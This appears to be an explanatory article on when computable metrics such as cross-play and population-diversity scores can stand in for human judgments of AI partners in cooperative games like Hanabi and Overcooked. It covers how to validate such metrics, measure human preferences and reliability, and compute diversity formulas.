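# When a Computable Training Metric Can Stand In for Human Judgments of an AI Partner

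## Why AI partners are trained on substitutes for human judgment

An AI partner is an AI system that works with a person on a shared task, such as a cooperative game. Developers often train AI partners with reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. This method needs rewards throughout training and an enormous number of attempts. The people who will work with the program could in principle provide the rewards, but they are far too slow. Developers therefore use a training metric, a number that a computer can produce without people and that serves to compare, select or train AI partners. This metric has to stand in for a human criterion, which is a judgment or outcome that researchers measure in people who work with the program.

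AI partners are trained on far more play than studies with people collect. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained each of their game-playing agents for a billion time steps. People in their study played at 300 steps a minute, so a billion steps would take more than six years without a break. The 114 participants were recruited for 20 one-minute rounds each, which add up to less than a tenth of one per cent of a single agent's training. For the card game Hanabi, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed a deliberately limited training budget of 100 million turns. A two-player game lasts at most about 70 turns, so this budget covers well over a million games. In a large human experiment on the same game, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and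 colleagues (2025) had 241 people play eight games each, which produced fewer than 2,000 games. People also get tired, and Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often quit once a perfect score is out of reach, which skews the remaining data.

### Two games

Most of the evidence comes from two games in which the players win or lose together.

In Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which identifies every card of one colour or rank in another player's hand. The team loses one of its three lives for a wrong play, and a perfect game scores 25. There are too few tokens to describe every card fully, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner points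 to a single red card while the red stack is empty, the card is probably a red 1 and the partner probably wants it played. A convention is a shared habit like this one, which gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect.

Overcooked is a commercial video game about running a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified research version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fill a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Both cooks can see everything, but they can't send messages. The difficulty comes from the floor plan. In one kitchen the cooks must circle a counter in the same direction or they block each other, and in another a wall separates them, so neither can finish a soup alone.

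### Self-play and private conventions

The usual way to train without people is self-play, in which an agent plays with a copy of itself. Self-play made chess, Go and poker programs superhuman, but Carroll and colleagues explain why that success may not carry over to teamwork. They consider a program that plans as if the other player never makes mistakes. In a contest, an opponent's mistake can only help the program. In their example, a plan worth 3 points against perfect play earns 7 when the human makes a mistake. When the players share the reward, the same assumption can hurt them both. The program chooses a joint plan worth 8 points, but the person turns the other way and both get 1, the worst possible result.

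Players who are flawless with their own training partners can fail together if they learned different codes. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four actions, A to D. Bob sees the action and guesses the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. One pair that trains together may settle on A, B, C, D for the four numbers in order, and another pair on A, C, B, D. Each pair plays perfectly, but if the first Alice plays with the second Bob, he gets 1 and 4 right and 2 and 3 wrong, for an average score of zero, the same as not playing. He can do better only by working out her code over repeated rounds. The reward favours neither code, so which one a pair learns is a matter of chance.

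Researchers measure the damage with cross-play, in which an agent plays with agents from separate training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tested Hanabi agents from what was then a leading method. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, the first agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

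A person who plays with a finished agent also comes from outside the training run. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working well with an unfamiliar partner without practising together. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and since the choice among them is arbitrary, two separately trained agents will match about one time in nine. Strangers do better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that both can single out. Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, applies this reasoning by randomly relabelling the interchangeable parts of a game. In Hanabi it relabels the colours, so a code that depends on one particular colour no longer helps. Adding Other-Play to the same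 leading method raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32.

In an Overcooked kitchen with two pots, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents use only the top one. The agent would wait for its human partner to take a soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. In the circular kitchen, agents that had learned to circle in one direction kept walking into people until the people gave way.

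### Training with a population of partners

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and the best response to a partner is the policy that scores highest with that partner. A self-play agent is at most a good response to itself, so the obvious fix is to train an agent with a different partner. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used half of the recordings to train a program to copy the players' moves. They then trained an agent to score as highly as it could with this copy, and tested it with a second copy made from the other half. A program that is trained on recorded human play and takes a person's place is called a human proxy agent. In a trial with 60 people, the new agents outscored the self-play agents, but by less than they had with the test proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the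 self-play agents' habits, which the proxy could not do.

Recordings also cost money, and Strouse and colleagues developed a two-stage method, Fictitious Co-Play, that doesn't need them. They first train 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents can arrive at different conventions. They keep three snapshots of each agent: the untrained network, the version that reached half the final reward, and the fully trained version. These 96 snapshots form a partner population, a set of simulated partners that here ranges from unskilled to expert. In the second stage, they freeze the population and train one new agent as the best response to all of it. Because the frozen partners can't adjust, the new agent has to learn to adjust to them.

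People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained with a human proxy. They also preferred it to each of the three, although the preference over the proxy-trained agent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

The follow-up tests are more informative about why. When Strouse and colleagues left out the early snapshots, so that every training partner was an expert, deliveries with a human proxy fell from 10.6 per round to 4.7. Keeping the snapshots and also varying the design of the partners' neural networks brought no improvement (9.9). Enlarging the population from 4 to 32 agents raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, and going on to 128 added almost nothing. Diversity can evidently take several forms, and a developer may add one that doesn't help.

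*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how Fictitious Co-Play misses differences in people's preferences. In a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so partners trained to score points all cook onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it. Training partners from more random starting points is unlikely to help, because they all pursue the same reward. Ni and colleagues found a different limit when they enlarged their population of Alices, where a single best response to all of them tended to settle into one compromise policy that did not adapt to any particular Alice.

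Still, the success of Fictitious Co-Play gave developers a reason to want a population-diversity score, which measures how differently the members of a partner population behave. The score is only indirect evidence of what a person will think of the finished agent, because that person never plays with the population. Using it to predict the person's opinion assumes that a higher score means better coverage of what people do, and that training turns better coverage into a better partner. The tomato soup case contradicts the first assumption, and the growing crowd of Alices casts doubt on the second.

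### What makes a score valid

Being a good partner, like intelligence or anxiety, is a construct, which means that researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from measurements. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" that researchers validate the inferences drawn from a test's scores, rather than the test itself. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later extended this idea to the actions people take based on a score. He held that validity is a judgment about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and worthless for another.

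Whether cross-play is a valid metric for AI partners depends on the conclusion drawn from it. A cross-play average of 15 is a valid measure of how well separately trained agents play together, but concluding that people will enjoy playing with those agents requires separate evidence.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this tradition to trials of AI assistance and lists two standard ways such an inference can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the measure covers only part of the quality. For example, a count of delivered soups leaves out whether the person spent the whole round dodging the other cook. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in the score that is unrelated to the quality, as when a population looks more diverse only because its members act randomly.

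### Four uses of a metric

Developers put training metrics to four uses, and each one asks more of the evidence than the one before.

The least demanding role for a metric is to describe behaviour. The description must be accurate, but nobody has to show that the metric tracks what people want. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measure how much less often a Hanabi player's cards fail than the literal content of the hints would predict. They interpret the difference as a sign of conventions. The difference was about 26 percentage points for experienced human players and about 22 for the most convention-reliant agents they tested. Those agents still scored higher, averaging 24.16 points a game against 18.52 for the humans, and Fukushima and Puphal state explicitly that their metric does not measure skill.

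The next step up is to screen out agents that score poorly. Hu and colleagues came to regard high cross-play as necessary for playing well with people, reasoning that an agent that cannot cooperate with others trained by the same method is unlikely to cope with a stranger. A developer who screens this way needs evidence that the rejected agents are poor partners. The agents that pass still need further testing. In a small trial by Hu and colleagues, the self-play agent used for comparison had a respectable cross-play score of 20.99, yet the 20 board-game club members who played with it averaged 9.15 points. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent.

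Testing every candidate agent with people would have been too expensive, so Strouse and colleagues paired the candidates with agents held back from training, including a human proxy, and used the scores to help choose which candidates to test with people. They called this a "cheap proxy" for performance with humans. A metric used this way has to rank competent agents correctly, which is much harder than telling them from bad ones. A metric can separate a random player from an expert every time and still rank two experts no better than chance. In this case, the agent that scored highest with the held-out partners also scored highest with people.

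The fourth use is as a training objective. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) added a diversity score to the reward of their partner population, so its members earned points for soup and a bonus for making the group's behaviour more varied. They reasoned that a more varied population is more likely to cover what people do. The effect of the bonus is visible in their video, where one cook throws an onion into a random spot. Whether meeting such a cook prepares an agent for people depends on how often people behave like that. Evidence about existing agents cannot settle this, because training produces new agents by raising the score, which can break any link between the score and human judgment.

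Evaluating a training metric means asking which human criterion it would replace, for which people and task, and for which of the four uses, and whether the evidence is strong enough for that use. Evidence for one use is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Siu and colleagues compared their metrics with people's ratings of eight finished agents, which is evidence about choosing among agents. They hope the same metrics will one day help shape the rewards for training new agents, but eight finished agents are not enough evidence for that use.

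## Measuring what people value in an AI partner

Before testing a training metric against human judgment, researchers have to choose which judgment to collect and check that people give it consistently. Studies differ in what they measure. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) treats the task score as the main result and adds a questionnaire on fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance, to check that the higher scores did not make the experience worse. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people rated each of three partners on qualities such as predictability and adaptability, then ranked the three. Any such measure omits part of what people value, a problem called criterion deficiency, so a metric can match the measure perfectly and still pick partners that people don't want.

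### What the team score hides

The team score needs no extra measurement because the game already records it, but one player can earn it for both. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured how much the two cooks in Overcooked relied on each other. They looked for pairs of actions in which one cook creates a condition that the other cook's action needs, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They counted the exchange as constructive if the onion ended up in a soup and the cooks were not just passing it back and forth.

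In the final study, 31 students played with agents from four training methods, including Fictitious Co-Play. In the kitchen with a dividing wall, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, teams with higher scores also had more constructive exchanges. The correlation was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. In an open kitchen, where one cook can do everything, it was 0.19. The agent with the best average score in the open kitchen earned 76 points with people and took part in fewer than two constructive exchanges per game. In the divided kitchen, the same agent earned 57 points, with more than eleven exchanges. People started more than half of the exchanges in the open kitchen, and the agents ignored 70 to 98 per cent of these openings. Some openings may have been accidental, since a person can put an onion down for other reasons.

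Biswas and colleagues report no ratings of the agents, so their results don't show whether the students minded. They may not have, since two cooks can split the kitchen, never exchange an onion, and both be content.

### Considerate partners and equal contributions

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, did ask people. In their game, a person and an AI agent chase moving targets around a circular arena. Each target is worth up to 15 points and disappears once either player catches it. The players aim for a high team score, but the screen also shows each player's contribution. All five agents use the same program, which plans up to three catches ahead, and they differ only in how they take the person into account.

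Each of the 287 participants played with two of the five agents. They played one three-minute round with each agent in an arena limited to 5 targets and another with each in an arena limited to 15. After playing with both agents under each limit, they rated both on eight statements, such as "The bot was competent", and chose the one they preferred. The table gives the share of pairings in which people chose each agent.

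| Agent | What it does | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Disregards which target the person is chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone the targets that the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Same as Omit, and keeps to the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Same as Omit, and pauses between catches about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
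| Bottom-Feeder | Same as Omit, and goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

With few targets, teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent, the one that people liked least. It collected the most points for itself, while the people who played with it had their worst individual results. Teams with the Omit agent scored almost as high with few targets and at least as high with many, so the agent's consideration for its partner lowered the team's score little or not at all.

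To find out what drove the choices, Mayer and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices between pairs into values on a common scale:

log [P(choose X) / P(choose Y)] = U(X) − U(Y)

U is the value a person places on an agent, estimated as a weighted sum of measurements. The gap between the person's score and the agent's score had a clear effect, but neither score did on its own. People preferred agents whose scores were close to theirs, and they minded falling behind the agent more than being ahead of it. When there were few targets, people also avoided agents that took targets they had already picked.

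The measurements from the game predicted 62 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The ratings predicted 84 per cent with few targets and 81 per cent with many. This comparison favours the ratings, because the same person gave them moments before choosing and probably wanted to be consistent. Even so, a developer who picked partners by the game measurements would often pick one that people would not choose.

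The Divide agent, which keeps out of the person's way, was the favourite when targets were plentiful, but such a partner would score low on a count of exchanges like the one for Overcooked. A preference measured in one version of a task also may not hold in another. Preference for the Bottom-Feeder fell from 67 per cent when targets were scarce to 44 per cent when they were plentiful. When targets are scarce, it leaves the valuable ones to the person, but when there are plenty, it visibly wastes time.

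### Choosing to play again

Choosing between two partners is easy, and it avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. But the choice only shows which partner a person prefers, and they may dislike both. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) added the option of having no partner.

Across three studies, their 501 participants played Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins of both colours. In the first study, players earned a point for any coin they collected, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour took two points from that player. Two of the four agents had learned to play only for their own points, and the other two had learned to play for the other player's points as well. In each pair, one agent played steadily, and the researchers replaced about half of the other's moves with random ones.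 Participants rated how "warm" and "well-intentioned" each agent was, which gave a warmth score, and how "competent" and "intelligent" it was, which gave a competence score.

In the first study, 101 people stated which agents they preferred. The two scores explained more of the variation in these preferences than the points people had earned (44 per cent against 36). People strongly preferred the warmer agent and, unexpectedly, slightly preferred the less competent one. Competence may have put people off because a selfish agent that plays well takes more of the other player's coins. In Hanabi and Overcooked, a partner cannot gain at the person's expense, so people may not dislike competence there.

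In the third study, 301 people each played one round with a single agent and then decided whether to play another round with it or alone. They were paid for their points, so the decision could affect their earnings. Warmth again predicted who stayed, and competence had no detectable effect (p = 0.88). McKee and colleagues conclude that stated preferences, which are cheaper to collect, correspond closely to what people do when they can leave. But the choice gives only one yes or no per person, and it doesn't show whether someone left because the partner was unpleasant or because they enjoy playing alone.

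### Ratings of particular qualities

A choice also doesn't show why the person made it, so researchers add rating scales. Many of these scales go back to the roboticist Guy Hoffman. His *Evaluating Fluency* (2019) defines fluency as the coordinated meshing of joint activities in a well-synchronised team, and provides questionnaire items and measurements for it. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) adapts his items to measure fluency, contribution, trust and capability. In one item, participants report whether they "had to carry the weight" to make the team better, which a team score in the open kitchen cannot show.

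Measures of fluency can fail to match how fluent an interaction feels to people. *MAD-TN* (2019) summarises a test by Hoffman in which people watched a simulated human and robot take turns at a task. Their impression of fluency was most closely related to functional delay, the pause between one partner finishing and the other starting, and was unrelated to how long the robot stood idle. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), people took objects from a robot that had adjusted its handovers to them. Functional delay fell, but the size of the drop was unrelated to how fluent people found the exchange (r = −0.09). The results may differ because viewers notice pauses that participants miss while their hands are full.

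Trust is a popular criterion, but trust ratings tend to follow the outcome of the task. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won a game with an AI teammate gave it an average trust rating of 3.36, while those who lost or drew gave 2.44. Winning is a fair reason to trust a teammate, but trust ratings may then add less information beyond the score than their name suggests. Trust also covers only whether people are willing to rely on a partner, and they may rely on it completely but resent having nothing left to do.

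Predictability is a narrower quality, and questionnaires sometimes combine it with others. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) includes the item "My teammate's actions were reliable and predictable" among its questions about trust. A person whose partner is a cook that blocks the same doorway every time could not answer this sensibly, because the cook is predictable but unreliable. Predictability can also conflict with adaptability. In pilot tests, Mayer and colleagues found that people saw an agent as erratic if it changed plans for small gains, and as rigid if it needed a large gain to change. They settled on a threshold of 20 per cent. Another weakness of adaptability ratings is that a person who never varies their own play gives the partner nothing to adapt to.

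*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two scales that offer a more systematic way to measure this. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 items about how the partner behaved during one stretch of work, such as whether it was dependable, whether the person could influence how it worked, and whether it could detect difficulties on the way to the goal. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items in three groups, covering the team ("The agent and I supported each other"), the person's own contribution, and the partner's contribution. People rate each item from 1 to 6.

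Three studies involved 409 people. In one, 182 people checked facts with chatbots, and in another, 133 electric-car drivers rated a trip planner on the first scale only. In the third, 94 students played Hanabi with another student, with a rule-based agent modelled on human play, and with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. They found out just before rating whether each partner had been human. Cooperativity ratings averaged 4.1 for the human partner, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the learning agent. The scale can clearly distinguish a poor partner from a decent one. Attig and colleagues leave it to future work to link the ratings to scores and errors.

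### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences rather than noise. It limits the correlation that a test of a metric can show, because the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For example, a noise-free metric that tracks the underlying judgment perfectly will correlate at only about 0.75 with human ratings whose reliability is 0.57, and a researcher who doesn't know that reliability may reject the metric even though it is good.

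One way to estimate reliability is to ask the same person again. Participants in the first Coins study met every agent three times, and McKee and colleagues found that the consistency of their ratings was 0.68 for "warm" and 0.57 for "competent", where 1 is perfectly consistent. Averaging several ratings cancels some of the noise. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Taking 0.57 as the reliability of a single rating, averaging three ratings raises reliability to about 0.80 and the ceiling on the correlation to 0.89.

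Another estimate comes from items that should measure the same quality. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic, compares the variance of the total score with the variances of the separate items:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of the total)

Cronbach's alpha approaches 1 when all k items rise and fall together, and it turns negative when they move in opposite directions. *Enhancing team performance with transfer-learning during real-world human-robot collaboration* (2022) reported a negative alpha for two questions about the robot's contribution, so their average would have been meaningless. In the same questionnaire, the items about people's own contribution had a respectable alpha of 0.82.

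The cooperativity scale had an alpha of at least 0.90 in every sample that Attig and colleagues tested, but the alpha for items about one's own contribution was only 0.37 to 0.50 in Hanabi. The students rated their own cooperation at 4.5 to 4.7 whoever they played with, perhaps because people think well of themselves, and perhaps because Hanabi players have no way to stop cooperating. A high alpha does not guarantee a good scale, since asking nearly the same question five times easily produces one.

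A training metric usually gives one number per agent, so each agent's average rating across people has to be reliable. With enough people, these averages become stable even if the individual ratings are noisy.

### Order, practice and comparison within a person

Averaging does not remove errors that push everyone in the same direction. For example, people improve during a session, so the last agent they meet works with a more skilled human. The standard remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants meet the agents in one order and half in the other. A tutorial or practice round also helps, since people improve fastest at the start.

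Mayer and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the agents and estimated its effect. Under their model, a person who rated both agents identically would choose the first one about 75 per cent of the time when there were many targets, and 53 per cent when there were few. The cause is unclear, but order evidently affects ratings and choices differently. If a study gave everyone the agents in the same order, researchers could mistake this order effect for a preference.

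Counterbalancing fully cancels order effects only if they are symmetrical. They may not be. For example, a mediocre partner may look excellent after a terrible one, while the terrible one may look equally terrible in either position. Researchers can check for this by comparing the ratings people gave to the first partner they met, before they had another to judge it against. This requires people to rate each partner straight after playing, as Attig and colleagues recommend. Rating both partners at the end, as in the target game, makes comparison easier but relies more on memory.

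Letting each person meet several partners is worth these complications because comparing two ratings from the same person removes differences in how generously people rate. Suppose that people's ratings of two agents correlate at 0.5 because some people rate every partner more generously than others do. A study in which each person rates only one agent then needs four times as many people to compare the agents with the same precision. A factor of two comes from getting two ratings from each person, and another from removing the differences in generosity. The one-agent design is still useful when meeting earlier partners would affect the answer, as with the decision to play on or leave.

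### When people disagree about a good partner

In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, the favourite agent scored 28.5 per cent more than the runner-up, and 48 of the 66 participants ranked it first. The other 18 preferred an agent that people did much worse with on average. In the target game, 14 to 29 per cent of people chose the Ignorant agent over a more considerate one, depending on the pairing. With many targets, Divide beat Delay by only 52 to 48 per cent.

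An even split can mean that nobody cares which partner they get, or that two groups care a great deal and want opposite things. Having the same people choose again can show which is true. If they are indifferent, their second choice will match the first about half the time, and if they belong to two camps, it will nearly always match. A metric has nothing to predict when people are indifferent, but two camps need separate criteria because the agent with the best average may suit neither. Small numbers can also produce an even split. Five agents make ten pairings, so about 29 people chose between each pair in the target game, and a result of 52 to 48 is compatible with a clear majority either way.

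### A single verdict or a profile

Because a training metric is one number and a developer eventually has to release one agent, there is reason to ask people for a single overall judgment. An overall judgment also lets people weigh the qualities for themselves, whereas a researcher who averages eight items has decided that all eight matter equally. Separate ratings may also overlap more than their labels suggest. In the Hanabi games of Attig and colleagues, the cooperativity scale and the items about the team correlated at 0.76 to 0.83. Someone who likes a partner may rate it higher on everything. Comparing a metric with ten ratings also creates ten chances for a match by luck.

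The same Hanabi data also provide the best argument for a profile. Ratings of the team were 1.6 points lower with the learning agent than with the rule-based agent, but the overall teaming score was only 1.0 lower because it included people's opinion of their own contribution, which did not change. On the cooperativity scale, the human partner scored 0.4 points higher than the rule-based agent. The individual items show where that gap came from and give a developer something to act on: people found the two equally predictable (3.7 each) but thought the human was much better at detecting difficulties (4.2 against 3.4).

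The weight people give each quality also depends on the setting. In the target game, feeling like a team predicted people's choices when targets were scarce, and fun and ease predicted them when targets were plentiful. In their written explanations, people focused on teamwork and seldom mentioned fun or ease, so asking them what they value isn't enough to determine these weights.

Even a long profile can have gaps. In *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams*, Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2024) took seven measures of effectiveness from an established survey of human teams and asked researchers whether they matter for teams that include AI. The 15 who answered considered all seven important. Studies of games rarely cover some of them, such as whether team members have opportunities to grow and learn. The list reflects the opinions of researchers, not users, but it is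 useful for spotting what a criterion omits.

A sensible approach is to choose one measure as the criterion in advance and use the profile to explain its results. If the two conflict, for instance when people choose an agent that they say left them with all the work, the developer learns something they could not have learned from either alone.

### A worked choice of criterion

Suppose a developer has trained six competent Overcooked agents, each with a different partner population. The population-diversity score is meant for choosing among finished agents like these, so the developer needs to know whether it predicts which one newcomers to the game will want.

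In the open kitchen, the team score is a poor criterion because one cook can earn it alone. Trust would partly measure the same thing as the score. The criterion is therefore a person's choice between two partners, which is closest to the decision the developer faces. A Bradley-Terry model converts these choices into one value per agent.

Six agents make 15 pairs. With 300 participants, 20 people get each pair and each agent takes part in 100 comparisons, so its win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an agent that wins 65 per cent of its comparisons from one that wins 45 per cent, but not from one that wins 60 per cent. Everyone practises with the same scripted cook first, and half of the people assigned to each pair get the agents in the opposite order.

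Participants then play with the same two agents again, in reverse order and under new colours. Mayer and colleagues used this disguise to keep people's second judgment independent of their first. If people pick the agent they really prefer 80 per cent of the time, their two choices will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A match rate near 50 per cent would mean the choices are mostly noise, and the developer should fix the criterion before testing any metric against it.

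After each partner, participants rate four statements, each about a single quality: the partner was predictable, it adjusted to what I did, I had to do more than my share, and we were a team. These ratings help explain participants' choices but do not count towards the criterion. In a final paid round, each person chooses between keeping their preferred partner and cooking alone. If most choose to cook alone, even their favorite of the six partners was unwelcome. This choice works only in the open kitchen, since nobody can finish a soup alone behind the wall. The developer should also repeat the main comparison in the open kitchen with new participants, because preferences can change with the task, as they did when the Bottom-Feeder lost its popularity after the number of targets changed.

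The developer should put all of this in a written plan before comparing the choices with any diversity score. The plan should also state that the criterion covers only what newcomers prefer within their first hour. Someone who wants a partner for months of regular play would have to ask people again after those months, when they have learned the game and have come to find the partner's habits either comforting or irritating.

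## Computing diversity scores and stating what they are supposed to show

The developer with six Overcooked agents now has a human criterion and needs a population-diversity score for each of the six partner populations. Researchers have proposed several formulas, which can rank the same populations in opposite orders. Some compare the actions partners choose, others what the partners get done, and others the kind of teammate each partner needs.

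### Three cooks in one kitchen

An invented kitchen makes the differences easy to see. The onion crate and the dish rack stand at one end, and the pot and the serving hatch at the other. A counter in the middle leaves two equally long ways round, both wide enough for two cooks to pass. There are three partners:

- Left carries onions to the pot and goes left around the counter, there and back.
- Right also carries onions, but goes right both ways.
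- Dish carries dishes to the pot, serves the soup, and goes left both ways.

Each partner trained with a teammate that does the other job. The teammates of Left and Right fetch dishes and serve, while the teammate of Dish carries onions. Each teammate is a best response to its partner. A team delivers five soups if one cook brings onions and the other brings dishes, and none if both bring the same thing.

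On every trip a partner decides what to pick up, which way to go, and which way to come back. Left and Right differ in two of these three decisions, and Left and Dish differ in only one. But an agent that has learned to work with Left can work just as well with Right and will fail with Dish.

### Comparing actions

Expected action variation measures how differently the members of a population act in the same situation. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a separate study from the Coins experiments. They run games with all the populations they want to compare and draw a shared pool of game states from them. They then place each agent in each state repeatedly and record how often it picks each action. The score is

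EAV = average, over all pairs of agents i, j and all states s, of ½ × Σₐ |πᵢ(a|s) − πⱼ(a|s)|

where πᵢ(a|s) is the probability that agent i chooses action a in state s. It runs from 0, when all agents act alike, to 1, when no two agents ever choose the same action. Left and Right differ by 0, 1 and 1 in the three decisions, which averages 0.67. Left and Dish differ by 1, 0 and 0, which averages 0.33. So the pair that needs only one kind of teammate scores twice as high as the pair that needs two. McKee and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, that different actions sometimes lead to identical outcomes.

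The score is an average over pairs of agents, so it does not count how many different behaviours a population contains. Two agents that always go opposite ways score 1, but a population of eight with four going each way scores only 0.57, because 12 of its 28 pairs agree. Sampling noise also affects the score when few choices are recorded. With ten choices per state, two identical agents that each toss a fair coin will appear to differ by about 0.18 on average.

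Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much an observer learns about which agent is playing by watching what it does. It is built on entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when an outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For a population,

JSD = H(average of the agents' distributions) − average of H(each agent's distribution)

When Left and Right reach the counter, their average distribution is half left and half right, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each agent alone is perfectly predictable, with an entropy of 0, so the divergence is 1 bit. The average divergence over the three decisions is 0.67 bits for Left and Right, and 0.33 bits for Left and Dish.

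*Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Hu and Foerster, 2021) applies the same idea to trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions in a game. Over whole trajectories, both pairs score 1 bit, the maximum for two agents, because a complete recording always identifies the player. This maximum is easy to reach. In a game of 400 steps, two agents that differ in a single step still score 1 bit, although their average is only 0.0025 bits per step. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) adds that this problem is worse with several players, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of agents.

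Lupu and colleagues deal with this by adding a setting γ, between 0 and 1, that controls how much of the game counts at once:

JSD_γ = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ|πᵢ) × (1/T) Σₜ log [δ̄ₜ(τ) / δᵢ,ₜ(τ)]

δᵢ,ₜ(τ) = product over all steps t′ of πᵢ(aₜ′|sₜ′) raised to the power γ^|t−t′|

Here τ is a trajectory of T steps, P(τ|πᵢ) is the probability that agent i produces it, and δ̄ₜ is the average of δᵢ,ₜ over the n agents. The formula gives the divergence between whole trajectories when γ = 1. When γ = 0, it treats each step separately, so a single odd move in a long game has little effect on the result.

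Another remedy is to compare the states that agents bring about rather than their actions. In *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement*, Szot, Jain and colleagues (2023) train a classifier to recognise each simulated robot from the states it passes through, and reward the robots for being recognisable. Robots then no longer count as different just because they take different actions that lead to the same state. But this would not help with Left and Right, because they walk through different parts of the kitchen and the classifier could easily tell them apart.

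### Variety among partners and randomness within one

The population entropy that Zhao and colleagues used as a training bonus is the entropy of the average policy:

PE = H(π̄), where π̄(a|s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a|s)

This is also the first term of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so population entropy is the sum of two parts:

PE = JSD + average of H(πᵢ)

The first part is variety among partners, and the second is the randomness of each partner's own actions. Suppose two identical partners, the Wanderers, carry onions and choose a side at random every time. At the counter, their population entropy is 1 bit, the same as for Left and Right, but the divergence between them is 0.

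Zhao and colleagues wanted both parts. They first defined a quantity called population diversity, which adds the average entropy of the individual agents to the average difference between them:

PD = (1/n) Σᵢ H(πᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(πᵢ, πⱼ), where KL(πᵢ, πⱼ) = Σₐ πᵢ(a|s) log [πᵢ(a|s) / πⱼ(a|s)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence term becomes infinite when one agent does something another never does, as Left and Right do at the counter. A reward without an upper limit can destabilise training, and comparing every pair of agents is slow. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained with population entropy, which they proved never exceeds population diversity.

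Their own measurements show how much of the score can come from randomness. Overcooked has six actions, so population entropy cannot exceed ln 6, or about 1.792. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, it was 0.988 without the bonus and 1.791 at the two largest bonus weights, so the population's actions, averaged across its members, were almost uniformly random. Their populations had five members by default, and five perfectly predictable partners can reach at most ln 5, or about 1.609. At least 0.18 of the 1.791 must therefore come from randomness within individual partners, and the actual amount could be far larger.

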